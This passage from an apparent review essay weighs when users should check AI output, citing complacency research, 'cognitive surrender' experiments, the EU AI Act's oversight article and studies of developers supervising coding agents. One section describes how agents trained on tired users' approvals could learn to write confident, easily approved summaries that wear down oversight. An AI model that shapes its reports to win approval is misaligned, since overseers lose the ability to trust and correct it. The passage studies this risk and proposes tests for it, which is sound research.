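Taking a small risk hundreds of times doesn't in itself make checking worthwhile, because the time spent checking grows as fast as the time lost to errors. Suppose the office worker hands over 400 jobs a year like the meeting agenda. She can expect about 20 errors and lose 200 minutes to them. Checking every job would take 1,200 minutes and save 160, so she is still better off not checking.

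Checking can become worthwhile if a few of the jobs are much riskier than they look. Suppose an error in one of every 200 jobs would lose her 20,000 minutes, perhaps because the agenda goes to an important client with a confidential note attached. The average loss from an error rises from 10 minutes to about 110, so a check now prevents an average loss of 4.4 minutes and takes 3. She can check only the risky jobs if she can recognise them. Otherwise, she should check every job, even though almost every check will seem like a waste of time.

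Errors can also share a cause. If a chatbot puts the wrong tax rate into an invoice template and she uses it 400 times, a mistake that wastes 10 minutes per invoice wastes 4,000 minutes in total. Checking the template once is clearly worthwhile, though checking each invoice may not be.

Risks also add up across people. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. A single user might reasonably ignore the risk in one conversation, but the company that runs the chatbot has a reason to build in protection that no single user would find worth the trouble.

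### Oversight that the law requires

The law limits this trade in some cases. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

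The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for problems, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires the system's design to help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

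The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

Article 14 is broadly compatible with the cost-benefit view, because it concentrates oversight where losses could be large and would fall on other people. It would not normally cover the office worker's report, and it does not generally require a person to inspect every result. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

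### What people want to hand over

Surveys suggest that people want to hand over a good deal of work, but seldom all of it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, using 45 tasks from nine areas of life. For one randomly chosen task in each area, each person said how much they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

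People chose "the entire amount" in 15% of answers and "none" in 16%. The rest were in between, with "a moderate amount" and "a lot" at about 26% each. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Workplace tasks averaged 1.96. People therefore seem to distinguish between tasks roughly as they should under the cost-benefit view, holding back most where feelings and personal values are involved.

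The evidence that people weigh the stakes is weaker. Wheeler and colleagues examined which judgements were linked to wanting more automation when the others were held constant, and trust in the AI had the strongest link. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. How much a task affected the well-being of people they cared about made no significant difference. This could be because the analysis already accounted for the area of life, which may capture much of the difference in stakes. But it could also mean that people hand over tasks because they trust the tool, without thinking much about who a mistake would harm.

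Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would want the AI to do the task, and concluded that many prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. About 66% of the usable answers asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% mentioned keeping review, approval or other control. People may have taken this for granted, since the question did not ask about it, but the answers are still only weak evidence that most users intend to check the work. The scenarios were hypothetical, so nobody experienced the effort of checking or the consequences of an error.

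According to Wheeler and colleagues, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied 844 tasks in 104 occupations and found that workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI agents. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. On the cost-benefit view, some of this extra involvement may be wasted effort. But workers may know about risks that experts overlook, or enjoy parts of the job.

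An earlier survey found even less desire for full automation. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that people decide what to delegate based on their motivation to do the task, its difficulty, the risk and their trust in the AI. They collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, with four options from "human only" to "AI only". Respondents most often chose to have the person lead and the AI assist, and no task had an average response close to full automation.

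Trust again had the strongest link with people's preferences, and risk had no significant link. The survey took place before modern chatbots existed, and each version had only about five responses per task. But both surveys raise the same doubt about whether people follow anything like the rule. If they did, they should be less willing to delegate when a failure would do more harm.

### Estimating the risk without doing the work

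The main objection to the rule is that users have to estimate p, L and d themselves, often after handing over the work from which they would have learned what to look for.

Boldt and Gilbert, in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, note that people decide whether to offload based on a view of their own abilities that may be mistaken. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites evidence that confidence in oneself may affect reliance on AI more than confidence in the tool does. A capable but insecure person might therefore defer to a tool that performs worse than they do. Offloading may itself distort these judgements, since Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, report that it impairs calibration. Users can also overestimate how likely their checks are to catch an error. In *The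 Decision to Verify* (2026), some people checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, which may repeat its mistake.

A defender of the rule can reply that rough estimates are often enough. In the invented cases, checking is worthwhile when an error would lose her more than 75 minutes. The loss from an error in the agenda is far below that threshold, and the loss from one in the report is 40 times the threshold, so she could misjudge either loss by a factor of five and still choose correctly. A poor estimate is most likely to change her choice when the loss is near 75 minutes, but there checking and not checking take about the same time on average, so the wrong choice does little harm.

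An unnecessary check also wastes only the three minutes it takes, while skipping a necessary one can waste far more. If she has no idea whether an error would waste 10 minutes or 3,000, she should check. She can often judge the size of the loss before she sees the result, because it depends on who will use the report and for what. She knows, for example, that an error matters more in a pricing decision than in an agenda.

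She can estimate p with spot checks. If she carefully checks 60 randomly chosen results and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the tool is wrong less than about 5% of the time. This assumes that the work stays similar and the tool doesn't change. Boldt and Gilbert suggest that people could also offload more sensibly if they estimated their own ability better.

The reply is weakest for silent defects, because spot checks reveal only the errors a user can find. If her checks catch just one error in five, the same 60 clean results are compatible with an error rate of up to about 24%. She could measure her detection rate by having a colleague change some figures in a correct report and counting how many she notices, much like the mutation scores in the Delft study. That also takes effort, so it makes sense mainly for work she hands over repeatedly.

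## The view that people give up more control than they realise

A rule for when to check helps only users who still decide whether to check, and critics of the cost-benefit view think many users no longer do. These users hand over work on purpose, but then let their checking lapse without noticing, and end up with much less control than they think they have.

An observer cannot tell a lapse from a choice. Suppose the office worker sends her thirty-first report without opening the survey. She made a choice, though perhaps a bad one, if she thought about what an error could waste and decided against a three-minute check, but she had a lapse if checking never crossed her mind.

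A lapse can develop gradually. At first she compares the main figures with the survey, and they match every time. Each match makes the next comparison seem less useful, so she rushes it and eventually stops checking. She then judges each report by how it reads. The chatbot's wrong figures come in the same confident prose as its right ones, so every report seems fine. Because she no longer looks for errors, she finds none, and she takes this as further proof that the tool is reliable until someone else finds a mistake.

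### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of complacency's effect on performance. NASA's incident reporting system already had a category for complacency by then. Forty people took part in two experiments using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored four gauges. The routine was supposed to detect and reset any gauge that went wrong. It sometimes missed a fault, and the participant then had ten seconds to spot it and press a key.

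*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some people, an automated routine caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, the routine alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also that they should focus on the other two tasks.

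People with the alternating routine were soon catching more than 80% of the faults the routine missed. People with the constant routine kept catching few of them, although both groups had been equally good at finding faults when they did all the monitoring by hand. The gap was not significant in the first block but was in each of the next eleven. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant group improved but still found fewer faults than the alternating group.

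The results suggest that people become complacent when a device performs consistently, even if it regularly misses faults. Within the constant group, people whose routine missed seven faults in every block watched it about as badly as people whose routine missed two. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed view of a device early on and keep it as long as the device behaves the same way. If so, the office worker could become as complacent about a chatbot that makes a few mistakes in every report as about one that makes almost none. However, each subgroup had so few people that the researchers could have missed a real difference.

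Complacency also depended on having other things to do. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the faults that the automated routine missed very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who answers email while an agent works is therefore at greater risk than someone who reads a finished report. A more charitable reading of the experiment is that people with limited attention were told to concentrate on two tasks and did so.

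### An assistant that was wrong on purpose

Unlike a gauge monitor, a chatbot explains its answers in fluent prose. The researcher Steven Shaw says that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when such an assistant is wrong. In three experiments and a small additional online sample, 1,372 people tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer to each question comes quickly to mind.

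In an invented puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $5.50 together, and the notebook costs $5 more than the pen. How much is the pen? The answer is 25 cents. Many people would say 50 cents, but then the notebook would cost $5.50 and the total would be $6.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. A hidden instruction made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

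The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Experiment and condition | Without AI | AI was correct | AI was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
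| 1. No time limit or reward | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2. No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2. Thirty seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3. No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3. Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The AI columns for the second experiment cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, which is partly why the figures are more extreme. The AI columns for the other two experiments include puzzles on which people ignored the chatbot. In the second and third experiments, the figures without AI come from one puzzle per person, for which the chatbot was unavailable.

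Time pressure made people less accurate with or without the chatbot. It did not make them consult the chatbot more (50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without a time limit) or follow its wrong answers more often (72% compared with 75%). Reward and feedback made people reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers (42% compared with 20%) and follow its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still did much worse with a faulty chatbot than without one.

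In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Some of this extra confidence was justified, because people with access got about 51% of the puzzles right if the chatbot was wrong half the time, five points more than people working alone. But their confidence was almost 12 points higher, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked for a rating after every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

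### Offloading and surrender

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from cognitive offloading. In their usage, a person who offloads delegates part of a problem but keeps reasoning about it, using the tool's answer as part of that reasoning. A person who surrenders adopts the answer as their own without evaluating it. Both count as offloading in the usual, wider sense, but the distinction is useful because it depends on whether the person keeps oversight. The office worker could let the chatbot write every word of her report and still be offloading in the narrower sense, as long as she asked herself whether the figures made sense.

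Shaw and Nave could not observe people's reasoning directly, so they inferred it from the answers people gave to puzzles on which they had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Shaw and Nave counted following the wrong answer as surrender and rejecting it in favor of the right one as offloading.

| What the person did | All experiments | With reward and feedback | With time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
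| Followed the wrong answer (surrender) | 73.2% | 57.9% | 80.0% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly (offloading) | 19.7% | 37.1% | 6.2% |
| Rejected it but still answered wrongly | 7.1% | about 5% | 13.8% |

People were more likely to surrender control to AI if they trusted it more, and less likely if they enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test.

This measure probably overstates surrender. It counts people as having surrendered even if they worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot gave the same answer. That may have happened often, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. In the first experiment, people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, compared with 69% when the chatbot was faulty. The difference of about 14 points is better evidence of harm than the 73%, because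 it leaves out mistakes that people would have made anyway.

### What workers say about their own thinking

Laboratory puzzles are very different from office work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. For each example, people said whether they had thought critically, and whether the tool had made different kinds of thinking, such as analysing or evaluating, easier or harder.

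People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more critical thinking and tended to find it took more effort, especially when they were evaluating and applying the AI's answers. People also said they did not think critically because they lacked time, believed it was not part of their job, or did not know how to improve an answer on an unfamiliar subject. Some had not been aware that it was needed.

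Lee and colleagues were concerned that people often relied on the AI for routine or low-stakes tasks. Each decision to do so may be sensible by itself, but routine work is also where people practise the judgement they need when something unusual happens, as Bainbridge argued about industrial plants. An office worker who never checks a meeting agenda may be out of the habit of checking when she gets to the price report. The rule for when to check applies to each job separately, so it leaves out this possible harm. However, a one-time survey cannot show whether habits from small tasks carry over to important ones.

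The survey also cannot show that confidence in the AI caused people to think less. They may have been confident about tasks that the AI does well, where less scrutiny was appropriate. The survey doesn't show how good their thinking was, either. Lee and colleagues note that people find it hard to observe critical thinking in themselves, so they asked about actions that reveal it, such as checking an answer against another source. But someone who sends a chatbot's text unedited may have considered it carefully first. The researchers also gave people examples of critical thinking beforehand to make the questions clear, and these examples may have encouraged people to see it in their own work.

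People who gave up control without realising it cannot report it, which is a further weakness of self-reports. If such lapses are common, surveys will tend to miss them, and people will describe more oversight than they exercised.

### How agents could wear down oversight

Unlike the office worker, who only has to judge a finished report, a person supervising an agent has to keep making judgements while it works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires.

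People who hold this view argue that someone has to watch an agent while it runs, because it can take actions that are hard or impossible to undo, and developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get their own work done. Plans, tool calls and results appear faster than the user can read them, and permission prompts keep interrupting. After approving many of these prompts, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Like the plant operators Bainbridge described, they have then lost track of what the agent is doing and are out of practice when a serious problem comes up.

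Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because its summary is short and confident. If developers count that approval as a success, they may unintentionally train the agent to write summaries that are easy to approve, whether or not the plan is good. Users would then scrutinise the agent even less, and their approvals would become even less informative.

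One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is under way. They also think that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. These are reasons to doubt that people will adapt in time, but they do not show that people can't. Mitchell and colleagues think that better explanations and activity logs would help but not solve the problem, because these tools still depend on the user's attention, which is declining.

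The argument is plausible, but it mostly links findings from different settings. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and do not measure it. A company could test part of the argument by doing something they propose, planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's work to see whether the user catches them. If users caught fewer and fewer over several months of the same kind of work, that would be good evidence that their oversight was getting worse.

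### When it is reasonable to trust the tool

Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a theory in which one person should count as an authority for another if a rational person would expect the authority to reach a more accurate conclusion than they could reach alone. Many people have good reason to expect this of a chatbot when they face a tricky puzzle, and the participants could hardly have guessed that a hidden instruction was making theirs give wrong answers.

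The average scores support this defence. In the third experiment, people who received neither reward nor feedback got 49.6% of the puzzles right with the chatbot available and 42.4% without it. Those who received both got 63.3% right with it and 64.2% without it. Access to a chatbot that was wrong about half the time either raised average scores or barely changed them. One that was right nine times out of ten would probably have raised scores a lot, even if people had never questioned it.

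The stakes were also very low, and people have little reason to work hard on a puzzle they will never see again. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, argues that even without AI, poor performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test may come from rational processes. If participants were merely saving effort on something that did not matter, paying them to be accurate should have made them more careful.

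People who were offered a reward and given feedback rejected wrong answers twice as often, so at least some of the earlier deference came from a lack of willingness, not ability. But they still followed most of the wrong answers, even though the feedback gave them a chance to learn how unreliable the chatbot was. Twenty cents is a small reward, and a larger one might have had more effect. Shaw and Nave also introduced the reward and the feedback together, so it is unclear which made the difference.

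Two other studies help to separate them, though neither is a direct replication. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined financial incentives without feedback. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and people could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, they got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

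In three of the experiments, some people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In one of these, people saw a reminder of the payments before every question. The payments raised the share of questions that people with AI declined to answer from 2% to 8%, and the share they got right from 11% to 16%. People without AI who faced the same payments declined to answer 41% and got 27% right. Money alone therefore made people somewhat more careful but left most of the AI's effect in place.

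Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that following the AI could not have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. Whether it was sensible depends on what people had reason to believe, and someone who knows that chatbots are often right may reasonably expect one to know about films. The drop in correct answers is harder to defend, because it suggests that some people gave up correct answers they could have reached themselves.

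*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how feedback affects people's reliance on AI advice. People discussed five science, logic and probability questions with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Before the last question, the model had been right every time in some groups and wrong every time in others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the reliable model's advice 67% of the time and the unreliable model's 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of having noticed whether their model was reliable.

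Reliance also tended to be high from the beginning and to fall only when people saw evidence of errors. People may start out trusting chatbots, so complacency may not require a long run of good results. The models in this study were instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary office chatbot, so the exact percentages may not carry over, but the need for feedback probably does. The office worker has a reason to be careful, because a mistake in her price report would matter far more than ten cents. But she usually has no one to tell her, soon after she sends a report, that the chatbot got a figure wrong.

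## The view that users should keep one part of the task for themselves

People who favor partial control think users should generally do one chosen part of a task themselves and hand over the rest. If the office worker had decided what the report should say before asking the chatbot to write it, she would already know roughly what the survey showed and wouldn't need anyone to tell her about the wrong figure.

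The best argument for keeping part of the task is that it replaces some monitoring with work. A user can stop monitoring without realising it, but they will notice if they skip a choice they have to make, such as what a report will recommend. Making the choice also gives them some of the background knowledge that Bainbridge's plant operators lost.

The part users keep can be small. Deciding what a memo should recommend may take ten minutes and writing the memo may take two hours, but a bad recommendation does more harm than a clumsy sentence. The user may also be the only one who can decide well, since a chatbot has no information about which proposals the manager has already turned down.

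### Seven ways to keep a part of the task

Suppose the office worker has to write a memo on how her department can save $40,000 next year. She gives a chatbot a spreadsheet of costs and asks for the whole memo. It recommends ending a $30,000 training program and cancelling $10,000 of software subscriptions. But a grant that isn't in the spreadsheet pays $25,000 of the training costs, and the department would lose that money if the program ended. The two cuts would save only $15,000. The memo also gives the travel budget as $42,000 instead of $24,000.

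She could have kept part of this task in several ways.

| Method | What the user keeps | What the tool does | Main effort for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying one's own logic | The reasoning, such as what to cut and why | Calculates and writes | Working out the reasoning and stating it clearly |
| Asking only for ideas | The choice among the ideas, and the writing | Suggests possible cuts | Doing most of the work |
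| Working in small steps | The division into steps, and a check after each | Carries out each step | More requests and more frequent checks |
| Attempting the task first | A complete first version | Comments on it | Doing the whole task once |
| Asking for reasons on both sides | The verdict | Argues for and against each cut | Reading and weighing both cases |
| Approving a plan | Changes to the plan, and the decision to go ahead | Drafts the plan and carries it out | Reading the plan closely |
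| Watching in order to interrupt | The power to stop the work midway | Everything else | Paying attention while the tool runs |

If she supplies her own reasoning, she might tell the chatbot to spare anything with outside funding and to look at subscriptions first. This prevents the mistake about training, and she will probably notice if the memo departs from her reasoning. But it doesn't protect her from flaws in that reasoning, and she may still miss the wrong travel figure if her argument doesn't depend on it.

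Asking only for ideas guards against more errors but saves her the least work. She would look up the travel budget herself, and would probably remember the grant when writing about training. The chatbot could still leave a good option off its list, and she might not think of it herself. The first two methods correspond to C3 and C2 in the Delft study, where students rarely used either as their main approach.

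Working in small steps lets her catch an error before other work depends on it. She could ask for a list of the main costs, compare it with the spreadsheet and correct the travel figure before asking for possible cuts. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends a similar approach when people know how to do a task but can't easily put that knowledge into words. A surprising answer shows them what their instructions left out. Seeing the training program on a list of cuts, for example, could remind her to mention the grant. Weiss also warns that as instructions become more structured, users can become less sensitive to anything the structure doesn't cover. Weiss did not test this advice, which is for people who already know their field.

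Some evidence comes from programming. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers use an agent on 33 bugs and feature requests in software they had worked on before. Some gave the agent the whole problem at once, while others divided it into smaller tasks. Those who worked in steps succeeded more often, but they used an average of 11.0 prompts per problem, compared with 7.0 for the others. They also read the existing code themselves on 83% of their problems, compared with 60%. The developers chose their own approach, so it is unclear whether the small steps, the extra reading or some difference between the people explains the higher success rate.

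If she attempts the task first, the chatbot can't influence her first thoughts, and its comments may reveal something she overlooked. She still has to do the whole task, so the benefit is mostly a better memo rather than less work. The comments also don't help if she ignores them.

Asking for reasons on both sides takes much less effort. The case for keeping the training program might include possible outside funding, which would prompt her to check. This method works best against one-sided advice and hidden assumptions. An error in both cases, such as the wrong travel budget, would be as hard to spot as before.

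Approving a plan takes little time, but people may approve a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an agent, built on the now outdated GPT-3.5, for six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit its plans, some could check and correct each action, and others could do both or neither. In one task, the plan put two currency trades into a single step, and the agent then carried out only one of them. Of the people who could not edit this plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, although it never produced the right result. Of those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% got the right result. Editing made the three plans that had been correct from the start slightly worse on average.

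A good plan doesn't guarantee good work either. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 22% of people who could check each action got the right result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. A plan to "compare the main costs, choose cuts and write the memo" is sensible, but the office worker won't learn anything about the grant or the travel figure by approving it.

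Watching an AI in order to interrupt it makes little sense with a chatbot that writes a memo in seconds. It is more useful with an agent that gathers the costs, writes the memo and emails it to the whole department, because the user can stop it before it sends anything. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers from August and September 2026, in which 57% said they watched their agents and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Watching therefore seems to help mainly with visible misunderstandings, and it requires sustained attention, which people find hardest to give.

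### How developers oversee their agents

Programmers were among the first to use agents heavily, so their habits give early evidence of which parts of a task people keep for themselves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers oversaw their agents at four points.

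Users set limits before giving the agent a task. They wrote standing instructions about the project, restricted what the agent could do and listed things it must never delete. How much they did varied widely, and some just used the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, whatever they set.

Developers also drafted a plan with the agent, questioned its choices and divided the work into pieces they could test separately. One supplied the logic by writing the few crucial lines of code and left the rest to the agent. Another had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it made one technical decision early in a project and a conflicting one hours later. Developers found it hard to know how much to specify. The agent misread the goal when given too little detail, but explaining everything could take more effort than the agent saved.

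Most developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the rest usually just glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers mostly handed over small tasks, which often took the agent a minute or less. When something went wrong midway, one developer found it easier to stop the agent and start again with a better prompt than to correct it.

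The developers talked most about reviewing the work afterwards. They read the changes, ran tests and asked for corrections. They found this harder than reviewing their own code because they had not thought the code through by writing it themselves. Each correction also meant another review, since the agent might have changed something else too. They were stricter with code that had to fit into a large existing system than with prototypes, where one developer was happy to let the agent "run wild".

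To make reviewing manageable, the developers took four shortcuts. They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof the code was correct. They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. For example, one developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

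Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Some are clearly safer than others. Passing tests are good evidence if the developer has made sure they cover what matters. But a developer who helped write a plan and then uses it to judge the result has checked only their own part of the work, and in the trip task a correct plan often ended in the wrong itinerary. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest shortcut, because the user relaxes oversight where they are least able to notice a mistake.

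Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and most had generous access to AI tools. The findings also rely on how developers described their work in interviews, and those descriptions may be more orderly than what they actually did.

The larger survey suggests that many developers keep control of planning. Wu and colleagues asked how independently agents worked on 11 activities. Developers were least likely to give agents high autonomy in planning (34%) and most likely in testing (53%). But general differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in these ratings, and those between activities for only 2%. Some developers give agents more autonomy across all activities, which would be unexpected if everyone were keeping the part that most needed a person.

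Keeping one part of the task also doesn't mean that users check the rest. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or running powerful commands, without looking closely. That can be reasonable for a familiar action, and the survey did not measure whether any harm followed. But a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code, so even an excellent code review would miss it.

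### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is a much larger study of what users keep for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

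On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, so most people seem to keep partial control without being told to. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. These percentages give every decision equal weight, so a user who made 70% of the planning decisions could still have left the most important one to Claude.

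The model also rated, on a five-level scale, how much each user seemed to know about the task, rather than how well they could program. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which accounting rules a program had to follow.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per instruction | About 5 | About 12 |
| Words of output per instruction | About 600 | About 3,200 |
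| Verified success after a session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% |

A session counted as a verified success if the model classified it as successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. Across all sessions, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people at the intermediate level or above, so most of the benefit came from having a working knowledge of the subject. Novices also abandoned 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

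Other differences between sessions explain much of the gap in work per instruction. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and several other factors, each step up the scale from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions. Over all four steps, that compounds to about 41% more actions, whereas the unadjusted number more than doubles.

These results fit the idea that users should keep the part they understand, since people who knew the subject could hand over more work at a time and still succeed more often. But the analysis does not compare people who kept the planning with similar people who gave it up. A model made all the classifications, judging expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well for other reasons might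 make its user look more expert. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the work.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Users also change how they keep control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. By default, the agent asked users to approve each action, but they could choose to have every action approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%.

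More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does before it next stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This may be partly right, but the figures do not show how closely anyone was watching. Automatic approval leaves more work running without a pause, so there is more to interrupt even if the user pays no more attention than before. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correction. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or correct something (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Even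 experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption. Some of those turns needed no intervention, but nobody knows how many.

### A test in a bargaining game

The developer studies describe which parts of a task people keep for themselves, but they don't test whether keeping them helps. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of help in an experiment where 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. The players' colored chips were worth different amounts to each of them, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could accept or decline.

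Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same AI model, and could decide on every turn whether to use that help. The researchers measured a group's gain as a percentage of the most it could have gained. In an earlier study, groups without AI averaged 53.7%.

| Help | What the player kept when using it | Share who preferred it | Group gain compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
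| Advisor | Could accept, change or reject the AI's suggested move | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | Made a first attempt, then decided whether to change it after feedback | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | Could read the AI's reasons but not change its move | 19% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21% preferred to have no AI help. People liked the Advisor most, although it brought almost no gain, and relatively few liked the Delegate, which brought the largest gain. One player who chose the Advisor liked having "full control". The Delegate would have spared players more effort, so this preference for the Advisor shows that people don't always give up control for ease.

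However, the Delegate's advantage is uncertain. It was no longer significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for three comparisons (p = 0.033 before the correction, 0.10 after), although they call it significant in the abstract. The groups without AI also came from a separate study, so they may have differed from the other groups in ways the researchers did not notice.

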